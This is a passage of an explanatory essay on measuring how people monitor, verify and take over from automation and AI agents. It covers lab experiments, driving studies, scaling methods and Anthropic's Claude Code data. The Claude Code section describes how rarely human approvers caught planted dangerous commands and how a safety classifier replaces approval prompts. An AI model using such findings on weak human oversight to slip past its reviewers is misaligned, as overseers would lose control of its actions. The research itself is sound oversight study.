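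The experiment also measured monitoring while the aid was silent, by counting how many readings participants opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault. During training, half of the participants had experienced faults that the aid did not report, while the others had only heard that this could happen. Those who had experienced such faults opened 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for the others. When the aid first failed to report a fault in the experiment itself, 18 percent of those who had experienced such faults in training overlooked it, compared with 80 percent of the others.

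However, the click count has no standard to compare it with, so it cannot show whether 14 readings a minute is too few or 19 is more than the job requires. It also did not separate people who noticed the first unreported fault from those who overlooked it, as the first group had not monitored significantly more. With 23 people, the comparison could have missed a real difference, but the same result would appear if noticing the fault depended on happening to look at the right moment.

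Training with unreported faults did not make people verify diagnoses more carefully. In a similar experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used false diagnoses in training instead. This did increase later verification, though 21 percent of participants still followed a false diagnosis. An earlier report from the same group found that training with false diagnoses did not increase checking when the aid reported no fault. People can therefore rely heavily on one function of a system and little on another, and a measure of monitoring describes only the function it covers.

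### Which readings should people have checked?

The score also depends on which readings are on the list. Manzey and colleagues used two lists in an experiment with 56 engineering students. One contained every reading relevant to a diagnosis, and the other only those necessary to confirm it beyond doubt. Suppose a diagnosis has six relevant readings, three of them necessary. If a participant opens all six at first and later only the three necessary ones, their score falls from 100 to 50 percent on the first list but stays at 100 percent on the second.

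Over three 40-minute blocks with a correct aid, people opened fewer of the relevant readings but still opened about 93.5 percent of the necessary ones. The decline counts as growing complacency if people should check every relevant reading, but as learning to check efficiently if they need only check the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues favour the second interpretation. The 60 percent figure from the experiment by Bahner and colleagues is based on relevant readings, so it is not comparable with the 93.5 percent.

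People also checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for faults that needed only two readings, and 91.1 percent for faults where they also had to intervene in the system and watch the effect. The shortfall on these last faults was largest among people whose aid would do the whole repair once they approved it. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions.

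Moray and Inagaki's objection suggests that someone weighing effort against benefit would skip the most demanding step. The list specifies what a complete check requires, but not whether it is worth the effort. In a second experiment with 88 students, one group received 20 correct diagnoses before a false one. If a full check took 12 seconds, checking all 21 diagnoses would take 252 seconds. This would save time only if accepting the false diagnosis caused a delay of more than about four minutes.

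The researchers can reply that they told participants the aid was imperfect and explicitly warned them to check before ordering a repair. Under that instruction, every reading left unopened was a lapse, however much time and effort opening it would have taken. But a low score then shows that people did not follow the instruction, which is weaker evidence of misplaced reliance than an estimate of that time and effort would provide. A hospital or control room using the same score would need to decide which checks were worth requiring.

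The second experiment also tracked how monitoring changed after a failure. Two of its groups worked through four 30-minute blocks, and one received a false diagnosis at the start. That group's trust ratings fell sharply, then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. Yet its members opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92.0 percent in the group that had not yet seen a failure. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, so the ratings would have been a poor measure of how much they checked.

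Across all four groups, 9 of the 44 people who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the false diagnosis at the end, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training cannot prevent people from following wrong advice. Experiencing a failure did not prevent it here either, but seems to have made it much rarer.

### Tracking where people look

Researchers use eye tracking when information is always visible, because there are no clicks to count. The equipment records where the eyes point, and the researcher marks out areas such as a gauge or the road ahead. Common measures are the share of time spent looking at an area, the number of glances per minute and the time until the first glance after an event.

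A share of gaze is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the pilots without an alarm in the drone experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues. It also depends on the demands of other tasks. If those tasks require someone's eyes for 50 seconds of every minute, that person can watch the gauges at most 17 percent of the time, however little they trust the alarm.

Onnasch and colleagues therefore included a group without an alarm in their study of 65 students, who monitored engine gauges while doing two other tasks. The other four groups had alarms that never sounded falsely but missed between 1 and 5 of every 16 faults. The researchers analysed eye movements separately for periods when the alarm was sounding and when it was silent, because they expected misses to affect mainly behaviour during the silent periods.

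All four groups with an alarm did better at the monitoring task than the group without one, and the group with the most reliable alarm did best. The group with the least reliable alarm, however, had to devote more attention to the monitoring task to achieve this improvement, and did worse on one of the other tasks. As in the drone experiment, frequent looking did not mean that people had stopped using the alarm.

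### Four weeks with a partly automated car

Laboratory sessions last a few hours, while drivers may use the same automation for years. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which combines cruise control with steering that keeps the car centred in its lane. On every trip, instruments recorded which system was on, the car's speed and location, whether the driver's hands were on the wheel and what else the driver was doing.

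The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they took their hands off the wheel or used electronic devices such as phones. The longer the volunteers had been using Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to be disengaged while it was on. Their odds of taking both hands off the wheel or handling a phone rose significantly compared with manual driving. With adaptive cruise control alone, disengagement was no more common than in manual driving.

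Manual driving is a useful baseline because people also pick up their phones in cars without automation. Other differences remain, though, because drivers choose when to switch a system on. If the volunteers came to use Pilot Assist mainly on quiet motorways, part of the increase could be due to the road. Part of the contrast with cruise control is also physical, because drivers using cruise control still have to steer and can hardly let go of the wheel.

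A study of ten volunteers driving one model of car cannot show how common the change is among drivers. Hand position and phone use are also only indirect evidence of monitoring, since a driver with both hands in their lap may be watching the road closely and one holding the wheel may be daydreaming. Reagan and colleagues call for more robust driver monitoring, particularly systems that track the head or eyes. These systems would detect a driver looking down at a phone, but they could not establish what a driver facing the road has noticed.

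### Looking without noticing

Both AutoCAMS experiments by Manzey and colleagues show how large the gap between monitoring and reliance can be. In the first, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed its only false diagnosis, although 13 of the 14 people without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Of those 18, 11 had a perfect verification score, meaning they had opened every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

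People who rejected the false diagnosis looked at each reading for longer than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it took no longer than usual. Those who rejected it may have looked longer because they had already noticed the contradiction. The two groups had spent the same time per reading in the earlier blocks, so this measure could not have predicted who would be misled.

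In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 people who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them, but four could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, although the reading they had opened was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

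Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and believe that these people kept checking as instructed but had stopped paying attention. The evidence comes from very few people and depends on their memory. The three who reported a normal flow may have inferred what the reading should have been from the diagnosis they had just accepted. However, an eye-tracking study that Manzey and colleagues cite had a similar result. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found that pilots in a simulator looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode but still made errors about the mode.

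These cases limit what any record of checking can show. Someone who never opens the evidence cannot have used it to verify the diagnosis, but opening all of it does not rule out complete reliance on the aid. Asking people what they saw helps separate careful checks from inattentive ones, but it is hard to do repeatedly because the questions interrupt the task and people who expect to be asked again will probably look more carefully.

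## Can monitoring, intervening and taking over be placed on one scale?

A driver whose car has automation may watch the road, touch the brake, take the wheel for a minute or leave the system off. A single scale from complete reliance to none would let researchers compare these behaviours. Such a scale would make sense only if the behaviours all reflect degrees of reliance.

### Nine behavioural measures

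Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, list nine kinds of behaviour that researchers have used as evidence of trust:

| Measure | What the researcher records | Taken as a sign of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Combined team performance | Correct decisions by person and system together | Better results, if the system is never wrong |
| Compliance and agreement | Share of recommendations or alarms followed | Higher share |
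| Decision time | Time taken to decide, often about a recommendation | Shorter time |
| Delegation | Handing over a task the person could do | More delegation |
| Stakes in a trust game | Money the person entrusts to the system | More money |
| Intervention | Taking control from the system | Less intervention |
| Reliance | Leaving the system alone when there is no alert | More reliance |
| Response time | Time taken to react to an event, such as an alarm | Longer time |
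| Verification | Double-checking or monitoring the system | Less verification |

Kohn and colleagues call intervention a "behavioral opposite" of reliance, which suggests a scale with these two at the ends and verification somewhere between them. They don't rank all nine measures, though, and some would be hard to place because they don't record what a person does. Team performance is a result, and the two time measures record how fast people act.

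The catalogue also groups behaviours that a graded scale would have to separate. It counts both watching a system and checking a particular output as "verification". It uses "intervention" for what some researchers call takeover, and has no separate entry for a small correction.

Kohn and colleagues conclude that compliance and takeover may be "incomparable". A person using a decision aid chooses whether to follow a recommendation, while someone who distrusts an autonomous system has to decide whether to assume complete control, which may involve several further decisions.

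### An illustrative ordering

The following ordering is an illustration, not a validated scale. It numbers six behaviours by their distance from complete reliance, using the example of someone who has an AI agent prepare a monthly sales report:

| Code | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delegating without checking | Sends the report unread |
| 1 | Monitoring | Watches the agent work |
| 2 | Verifying | Compares the totals with the sales records |
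| 3 | Correcting | Changes a wrong total and lets the agent continue |
| 4 | Taking over | Stops the agent and finishes the report by hand |
| 5 | Refusing to use the system | Writes the report without the agent |

Monitoring, intervening and taking over can be placed on one scale only if different observers assign the same codes to the same behaviour, the order of the codes is defensible, and the codes describe one underlying dimension.

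Researchers can test the first requirement by having two observers code the same recordings. Suppose each classifies 100 video clips and they give the same code to 80. Some of these matches would happen by chance. If each observer codes 70 clips as monitoring, 20 as verifying and 10 as correcting, random coding in those proportions would produce matches in 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54 percent of the clips. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

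kappa = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

The observers therefore achieved 57 percent of the possible improvement over chance, which is less impressive than 80 matches out of 100. They would probably disagree most about whether someone is monitoring or verifying, because glancing at a total can look the same as comparing it with a remembered figure.

The observers also need a rule for periods that contain several behaviours. If a driver watches the automation for 59 minutes and steers by hand for one, the observers would code the hour as 1 if they record the most common behaviour and as 4 if they record the strongest.

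The order is easiest to defend at the ends of the scale. In the middle, a driver who takes the wheel for three seconds gets a 4, while an editor who rewrites half of an AI's draft sentence by sentence gets a 3, although the editor has replaced far more of the system's work. The code also depends on how often the system fails. Suppose someone checks 20 outputs from each of two systems and corrects every error. If the first system makes one error and the second makes ten, this person gets nineteen 2s and one 3 with the first, and ten 2s and ten 3s with the second. They would appear to rely less on the second system, although they checked both in the same way.

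### The Guttman test

In the 1940s, the social scientist Louis Guttman proposed a test of whether a set of items forms a single ordered scale. Anyone who can lift 50 kilograms can also lift 30 and 10, so if we know the heaviest of these weights a person can lift, we know which of the others they can lift. Similarly, if the behaviours in the ordering form one scale, anyone who shows a stronger step away from reliance should also show the weaker ones.

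Refusing to use the system fails this test immediately, because a person who never uses a system has nothing to monitor or correct. A researcher could record use and non-use separately and apply the scale only to people who use the system. Delegating without checking is the absence of the other steps, so four behaviours remain. Suppose 40 people use a system for a week:

| Monitored | Verified | Corrected | Took over | People | Fits the scale? |
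|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 6 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No | 10 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 8 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 6 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes | 4 | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 | No |

The usual summary is the coefficient of reproducibility, which is 1 minus the share of entries that would have to change for every record to fit. Each of the six misfits needs one change, from "yes" to "no" under taking over. There are 40 × 4 = 160 entries, so the coefficient is 1 − 6/160, or 0.96. By convention, 0.90 is good enough, so these data pass easily. Yet 6 of the 10 people who took over had neither verified nor corrected anything. The coefficient is high mainly because most people never took over, so each step is worth checking separately.

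Real people also skip steps in the ordering. In Schuler's alarm experiment, people whose alarms were mostly false came to ignore many of them without looking at the photographs, even though the ordering puts verification before any rejection. A driver may likewise take the wheel on a winding road because they enjoy driving, without having watched the automation first.

The test is also meaningful only if everyone had the opportunity to take each step. If the system made no errors during the week, we can learn little about a person from a lack of corrections. The software may also impose the order. If users must open a report before changing it, everyone who corrected the report will also have opened it, which makes the behaviours look like a scale regardless of why people did them.

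### Why an average code can mislead

Even if the behaviours pass these tests, the codes only rank them. Averaging the codes treats the steps between them as equal, with no obvious justification, so that moving from delegating to monitoring counts as much as moving from correcting to taking over.

Suppose in one group of ten decisions, people delegate without checking five times and take over five times. In a second group of ten, they verify eight times and correct twice. The average codes are 2.0 and 2.2, so the second group appears to rely slightly less. A researcher who considers taking over a much bigger step than correcting might code it as 6 instead of 4. The behaviours would keep the same order, but the first group's average would rise to 3.0, and that group would appear to rely less than the second.

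The share of decisions that reach at least a given step does not depend on the numbers:

| Step reached or passed | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 50% | 100% |
| Verifying | 50% | 100% |
| Correcting | 50% | 20% |
| Taking over | 50% | 0% |

These shares show that the first group's decisions fell at the ends of the scale, while the second group's fell in the middle. Another summary that uses only the order is the chance that a randomly chosen decision from one group is further from reliance than one from the other. Here that chance is 50 percent, so neither group relied less overall.

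Researchers can study the effect of a factor such as workload with ordinal regression, which estimates how workload changes the odds of reaching each step without assigning distances between the steps. The most common version assumes that the odds change by the same factor at every step. This assumption would fit the two groups badly, because the second was more likely to reach verifying but less likely to reach taking over.

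Simpler measures raise a related concern. Researchers often convert counts into average rates, so that four instances of compliance and one of non-compliance become a "trust rate" of 0.8. Kohn and colleagues point out that this makes the analysis easier but hides changes within the period and may introduce statistical errors.

### Intervention as a matter of degree

Automated parking is convenient for studying intervention because each manoeuvre is short and the driver can stop it at any point. Kohn and colleagues cite two studies by Tenhundfeld and others (2019, 2020) of how much drivers intervened while a car parked itself. More intervention was associated with more distrust of the system.

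The degree of intervention can mean how often drivers intervene or how much of the manoeuvre they take over each time. Suppose one driver brakes briefly in three of ten parking manoeuvres and then lets the car continue, while another takes the wheel in three of ten and parks by hand. Both have an intervention rate of 30 percent, but the second driver replaces the system for much longer. To capture this difference, a researcher also has to record when each intervention began, how long it lasted and whether the driver or the system finished parking.

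de Visser, Phillips and colleagues, in *Trust in Automated Parking Systems*, compared people parking a Tesla Model X by hand with the same car's Autopark feature, in both perpendicular and parallel spaces. They recorded interventions together with parking success, duration, ratings of trust and workload, and the eye and head movements people made to monitor the automation. Records like these allow a direct test of part of the ordering, because a researcher can examine whether the people who intervened had also been watching.

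A driver who does not intervene may still distrust the system. Kohn and colleagues cite Lee and Moray's proposal that operators prefer manual control but are reluctant to switch between modes. On this account, as in Gao and Lee's model, people intervene only when they distrust the system enough to overcome that reluctance.

One way around this is to record the wish to intervene separately from the act. In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, people rode in simulated automated vehicles that recorded their "intent to takeover" but did not respond to it, so the automation kept control throughout. The experimenters told them that the vehicles would not respond and were 100 percent reliable. Knowing that the wish will have no effect may change how readily people express it.

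### Takeover time

Researchers often measure how long drivers take to resume control after a hazard appears or the car asks them to. The usual reasoning is that people who trust the automation are less prepared and so respond more slowly, according to Kohn and colleagues. They describe the evidence as mixed and note that some researchers advise caution.

Decision time is interpreted in the opposite way, since a quick decision to follow a recommendation counts as a sign of trust. A request to take over is both an event that calls for a response and a recommendation from the system, so a driver who grabs the wheel after one second may have been watching because they distrusted the automation, or may have obeyed at once because they trusted its warning.

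A slow response is just as ambiguous. One driver may take four seconds because they were reading a message. Another may have been watching the road, seen the car already braking, and used the four seconds to decide whether to steer as well. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know where each driver was looking before the request. It also helps to separate the time until the driver looked up from the time until they acted, as Wickens and colleagues did with pilots' responses to alarms.

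Drivers who never take over have no takeover time. If three drivers respond after two, three and four seconds and a fourth does nothing, the average is three seconds. This average leaves out the driver who may have relied most on the automation. Reporting the percentage of drivers who had taken over by each second would include all four.

*Do you trust me?*, a study of drivers' responses to automated evasive manoeuvres, shows why inaction is hard to interpret. Participants used an automated car on public roads while an experimenter in the back seat secretly did part of the automation's work. Most drivers did not intervene when the car manoeuvred around a hazard that suddenly came into view. The study concludes that after a couple of hours, most drivers trusted the system enough to let it act. It had no trust questionnaire, and this interpretation rests partly on earlier research that linked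 trust to inaction. But drivers might also do nothing because they are startled, or because the manoeuvre is over before they can decide.

### Forced and chosen takeovers

A driver who takes over because the car asks them to is following the system's instruction, so scoring this takeover as a 4 would count obedience as a step away from reliance. Suppose two drivers each take over 12 times in 20 hours of automated driving. If the car requested ten of the first driver's takeovers but only two of the second's, the second driver chose to take over five times as often, despite the equal totals. The first driver may have received more requests because they drove through more roadworks.

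The two kinds of takeover therefore need different denominators. For chosen takeovers, a natural one is the time spent with the automation on, which gives the first driver 0.1 takeovers an hour and the second 0.5. For forced takeovers, it is the number of takeover requests, which gives a compliance rate. Ranes and colleagues made the same distinction when they separated switching automation on unprompted from switching it on after a prompt.

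Forced takeovers can also influence what people do next. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) measured trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives. Trust fell after a system-initiated takeover and then recovered. A chosen takeover shortly after a forced one may therefore reflect a temporary loss of trust rather than the driver's usual attitude.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

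Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action. Users could instead let it work without asking, which Anthropic calls auto-approval, and interrupt it at any time. The data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore provide a test of the single scale outside the laboratory.

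| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) | Sessions |
| Interruption | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% | Turns |

A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. On a single reliance scale, more auto-approval counts as more reliance and more interruption as less. Anthropic's explanation is that people first check the agent's actions before they happen, then, as they gain experience, let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

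The Decoder, a news site, drew a different conclusion from the same data, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the figures, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns per hundred.

The two rises are hard to compare because one is in a share of sessions and the other in a share of turns. A 20-turn session would have one interruption on average at the lower interruption rate and 1.8 at the higher one. Anthropic also reports the two rates separately, so readers can't tell whether the same sessions contribute to both. Suppose 40 of 100 equally long sessions are auto-approved. An overall interruption rate of 9 percent could mean that users interrupted 9 percent of turns in every session, or that they interrupted 15 percent of turns in the 60 sessions they approved by hand and none in the other 40. Only the first case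 would show people handing over control while remaining ready to step in.

Alternatively, people may have changed how they stepped in but not how often. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. Suppose a new user steps in during 10 of 100 turns, rejecting a request in five and interrupting in five. With more experience, the same user rejects a request in one turn and interrupts in nine. The interruption rate has risen from 5 to 9 percent, but the user still steps in during 10 of 100 turns.

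Interruptions don't all belong at one point on the ordering either. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is close to code 3. In 7 percent, they wanted to do the next step themselves, which is close to code 4. But in another 7 percent, they had received enough help to continue alone, and in 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

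### Did the same users change?

Anthropic pooled sessions from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and arranged them by how many sessions each account had completed. It does not report following the same people from their first session to their 750th. To reach 750 sessions by publication, 152 days after that date, a user had to average about five a day. The most experienced users were therefore unusually heavy users, who may have differed from the rest from the start.

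If the users who auto-approve most are also the ones who keep using the tool, that could produce the entire rise in auto-approval even if no user changed their behaviour. Suppose a quarter of new users are enthusiasts who auto-approve 40 percent of their sessions, and the rest auto-approve 13.3 percent. Together they auto-approve about 20 percent (0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 13.3). If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the rate among experienced users is 40 percent. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare early and late sessions of the same users.

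A later Anthropic report on Claude Code analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. That averages 1.7 sessions per person, too few to follow most people's development through hundreds of sessions.

Anthropic gives two further explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and users did interrupt Claude Code more often on complex tasks. The original default also required approval for every action, so some people may have auto-approved more later because they had found the setting they wanted from the start.

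Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This does not necessarily contradict the rise in interruptions, which was measured per turn and by users' experience rather than per session across a workforce over several months. Staff may also have had fewer reasons to step in if the agent improved during those months.

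### The case for two dimensions

Anthropic's interpretation suggests that the single scale combines two things: how much control a person hands over, and how ready they are to step in. For users of a coding agent, this gives four combinations:

| | Ready to step in | Not ready to step in |
|---|---|---|
| Little control handed over | Reads each command before approving it | Approves each command unread |
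| Much control handed over | Auto-approves, watches and interrupts | Auto-approves and goes to lunch |

Drivers also give the car much of the control while staying ready to take over. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of groups in a Tesla Model X, one driver let the car steer itself through a sharp turn while another vehicle passed in the opposite lane. The driver did not grab the wheel but was ready to stop it if it kept turning. A record of who was steering would show complete reliance but not the driver's readiness to take over.

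A single scale handles such cases poorly. Suppose a new user of Claude Code checks every action and corrects the agent in 5 of 100 turns, while an experienced user watches without checking each action and corrects the agent in 9. The experienced user relies more on the agent if we measure the share of turns that reach at least verifying (9 percent, against 100 for the new user), but less if we measure the share that reach at least correcting (9 percent, against 5).

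Some classifications of work with AI agents combine the two dimensions. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a practitioner's guide to coding agents, Osmani describes one level as handing over a task with clear limits while staying nearby, "able to interrupt". Someone who hands over the same task and leaves the room would not fit that level, even though they have delegated just as much work.

### What does a 97 percent approval rate show?

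The remaining combination, in which users hand over little control but are not ready to step in, is hard to recognise from a log of approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many users click "approve" reflexively, without reviewing each command.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that interpretation. It published the figure while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so users don't have to approve each one. If people barely read the approval prompts, replacing them reduces safety only slightly. Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models working for longer.

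The approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97 percent of commands are fine, a user who checks each one carefully will still approve 97 percent. Anthropic contrasts the 3 percent of prompts that users reject with the 39 percent of plans they reject when the agent proposes how to do a task. This shows that users do sometimes object, but they may also have better reasons to reject a plan, for instance because the agent misunderstood what they want.

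The 97 percent also covers only the actions for which the agent asked permission. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed all prompts. If rules allow 800 of 1,000 actions to run without a prompt and the user approves 194 of the other 200, the approval rate is 97 percent. But the agent carries out 994 actions, and the user could review at most 200.

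An experiment in the same post provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. This is a failure-detection test like those Parasuraman and colleagues used, and it shows that people can have formal control over every action but rarely use it to stop a dangerous one.

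Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people and does not track anyone's decline. The exact percentages may not apply to ordinary users, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose.

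The change of default also affects future measurements. Users previously had to change a setting to stop approving actions by hand, but now that auto mode is the default, they have to change one to resume. The share of sessions without manual approval could therefore jump in a single week, even if users trusted the agent no more than before. A comparison of data from before and after the change would need to separate users who chose a mode from those who kept the default.

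### The case for one dimension

The main practical argument for a single dimension is that readiness is hard to measure. A log records whether a user turned on auto-approval, but researchers have to infer readiness from interruptions, gaze or responses to planted errors. A user who watches closely and sees nothing wrong will not interrupt, and so looks the same in the log as one who has left the room. Adding a poor measure of readiness as a second dimension may make the results less reliable without making them more informative.

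The Claude Code data don't prove that two dimensions are necessary either. If experienced users now interrupt the agent where they once rejected a prompt, only how they step in has changed. If heavy users behaved differently from the start, the two rising curves reflect differences between users rather than changes in how anyone supervises the agent.

One scale may also be adequate for a narrow task. When a pharmacist reviews prescriptions that a system has flagged, the hospital may require them to open the record before changing a dose, and to change the dose before taking over the case. Because each step requires the one before it, the scale describes how far the pharmacist went with each prescription, although it would not be comparable with a scale for drivers.

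An experiment could test whether two dimensions are needed by planting the same errors in sessions with manual approval and sessions with auto-approval. If people who handed over more control consistently caught fewer errors, a researcher could infer how ready they were to step in from how much control they had handed over, and one scale might be enough. If some people caught most errors under auto-approval while others missed most of them under manual approval, the researcher would need to report control and readiness separately. Anthropic's experiment covers only the manual half of this comparison, because all of its human testers approved commands by hand.

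## How can justified reliance be told from unjustified reliance?

Anthropic had planted the dangerous commands itself, so it could conclude that its testers approved too much. In a log of ordinary work, nobody may know which outputs were wrong, so an approval rate of 97 percent could be excellent or disastrous. The same problem arises with trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers on attempts to bring people's trust into line with a system's abilities. It leaves out studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because a rise in trust can't be judged without knowing how good the system is.

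### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

Once the right answers are known, the usual approach is to calculate two error rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

In the example of 100 loan decisions, the person is right in 70 cases before seeing any advice and the system is right in 80. They disagree in 38 cases, of which the system is right in 24 and the person in 14. Suppose two loan officers, Carol and Dan, each start from this position and switch to the system's answer 23 times. Carol makes 16 correct switches and 7 harmful ones, while Dan makes 21 correct and 2 harmful.

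| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

Both officers agree with the system in 85 percent of their final answers, but Carol is right in 79 cases and Dan in 89. Someone who made 23 switches could have ended up with as few as 65 correct answers if they made all 14 possible harmful switches, or as many as 93 if they made none.

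Carol accepted 13 of the 20 wrong outputs, so her over-reliance rate is 65 percent. But she had already made 6 of those 13 errors before she saw the advice. An officer who never looked at the advice would make the same 6 errors and have an over-reliance rate of 30 percent.

The under-reliance rate has the opposite problem. Carol rejected 8 of the 80 right outputs, or 10 percent. That rate seems low because 56 of the 80 only confirmed what she already thought. When she was wrong and the system could have corrected her, she rejected its advice in 8 of 24 cases, or 33 percent.

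### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, remove both distortions by counting only cases in which the first answer and the advice differed, and one of them was right. They define two measures:

relative AI reliance = correct switches / cases where the person was initially wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals / cases where the person was initially right and the advice wrong

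| Measure | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 85% | 85% |
| Over-reliance rate | 13/20 = 65% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 8/80 = 10% | 3/80 = 4% |
| Relative AI reliance | 16/24 = 67% | 21/24 = 88% |
| Relative self-reliance | 7/14 = 50% | 12/14 = 86% |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 89% |

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person initially agreed with the AI, because an unchanged answer does not show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone into an error and one that repeats an error the person would have made alone.

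The two relative measures describe how people handle disagreement, so they leave out the six shared errors. The bank loses money on those errors too, and the advice may have contributed to them, because Carol might have reconsidered if the system had not agreed with her. A full account of the harm should include them as well.

The two measures can also show whether the person improves on the AI's advice. An officer who always followed the advice would get 80 cases right. Compared with that officer, Carol gained 7 by refusing wrong advice and lost 8 by refusing right advice, for a total of 79. Dan gained 12 and lost 3, for a total of 89. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and AI together do better than either would alone. Dan meets this standard, but Carol would have needed 81.

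### Could people tell good advice from bad?

An officer who switches at random has an expected total of 100 percent across the two relative measures, whatever the switching rate. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would give an expected 50 percent on each. Switching at random in 61 percent of disagreements, as often as Carol and Dan switched, would give an expected 61 percent on relative AI reliance and 39 percent on relative self-reliance. The amount by which the total exceeds 100 percent therefore indicates how well someone tells right advice from wrong. Carol's total is 117 percent and Dan's is 173 percent.

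This total changes the interpretation of an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. They asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
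| Total | 101.5% | 108.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who received only advice switched to it in 29.6 percent of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 28.1 percent of the cases where it would have misled them. They were generally reluctant to switch, and hardly better than chance at choosing when to. The 71.9 percent of cases in which they rejected misleading advice is therefore weak evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues interpret it that way.

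Because the explanation raised relative AI reliance without significantly lowering relative self-reliance, Schemmer and colleagues conclude that it did more than make people follow the AI more often. The total of the two measures rose by about 7 percentage points, but the uncertainty in the four rates implies a standard error of about 6 points for that rise. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

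Explanations can also improve one measure while making the other worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations only showed which features mattered. But they had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. One would expect both results if examples mainly made the advice more persuasive.

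A single score for appropriate reliance would hide such a trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study warns against concluding that explanations helped people recognise errors.

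The score can rise simply because the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people accept an extra 5 percent of its right outputs and an extra 5 percent of its wrong ones. They accept four more right outputs and one more wrong one, so the share of cases handled appropriately rises by three percentage points. If the AI were right in only 20 cases, the same effect would lower the share by three points.

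### What 22 studies measured

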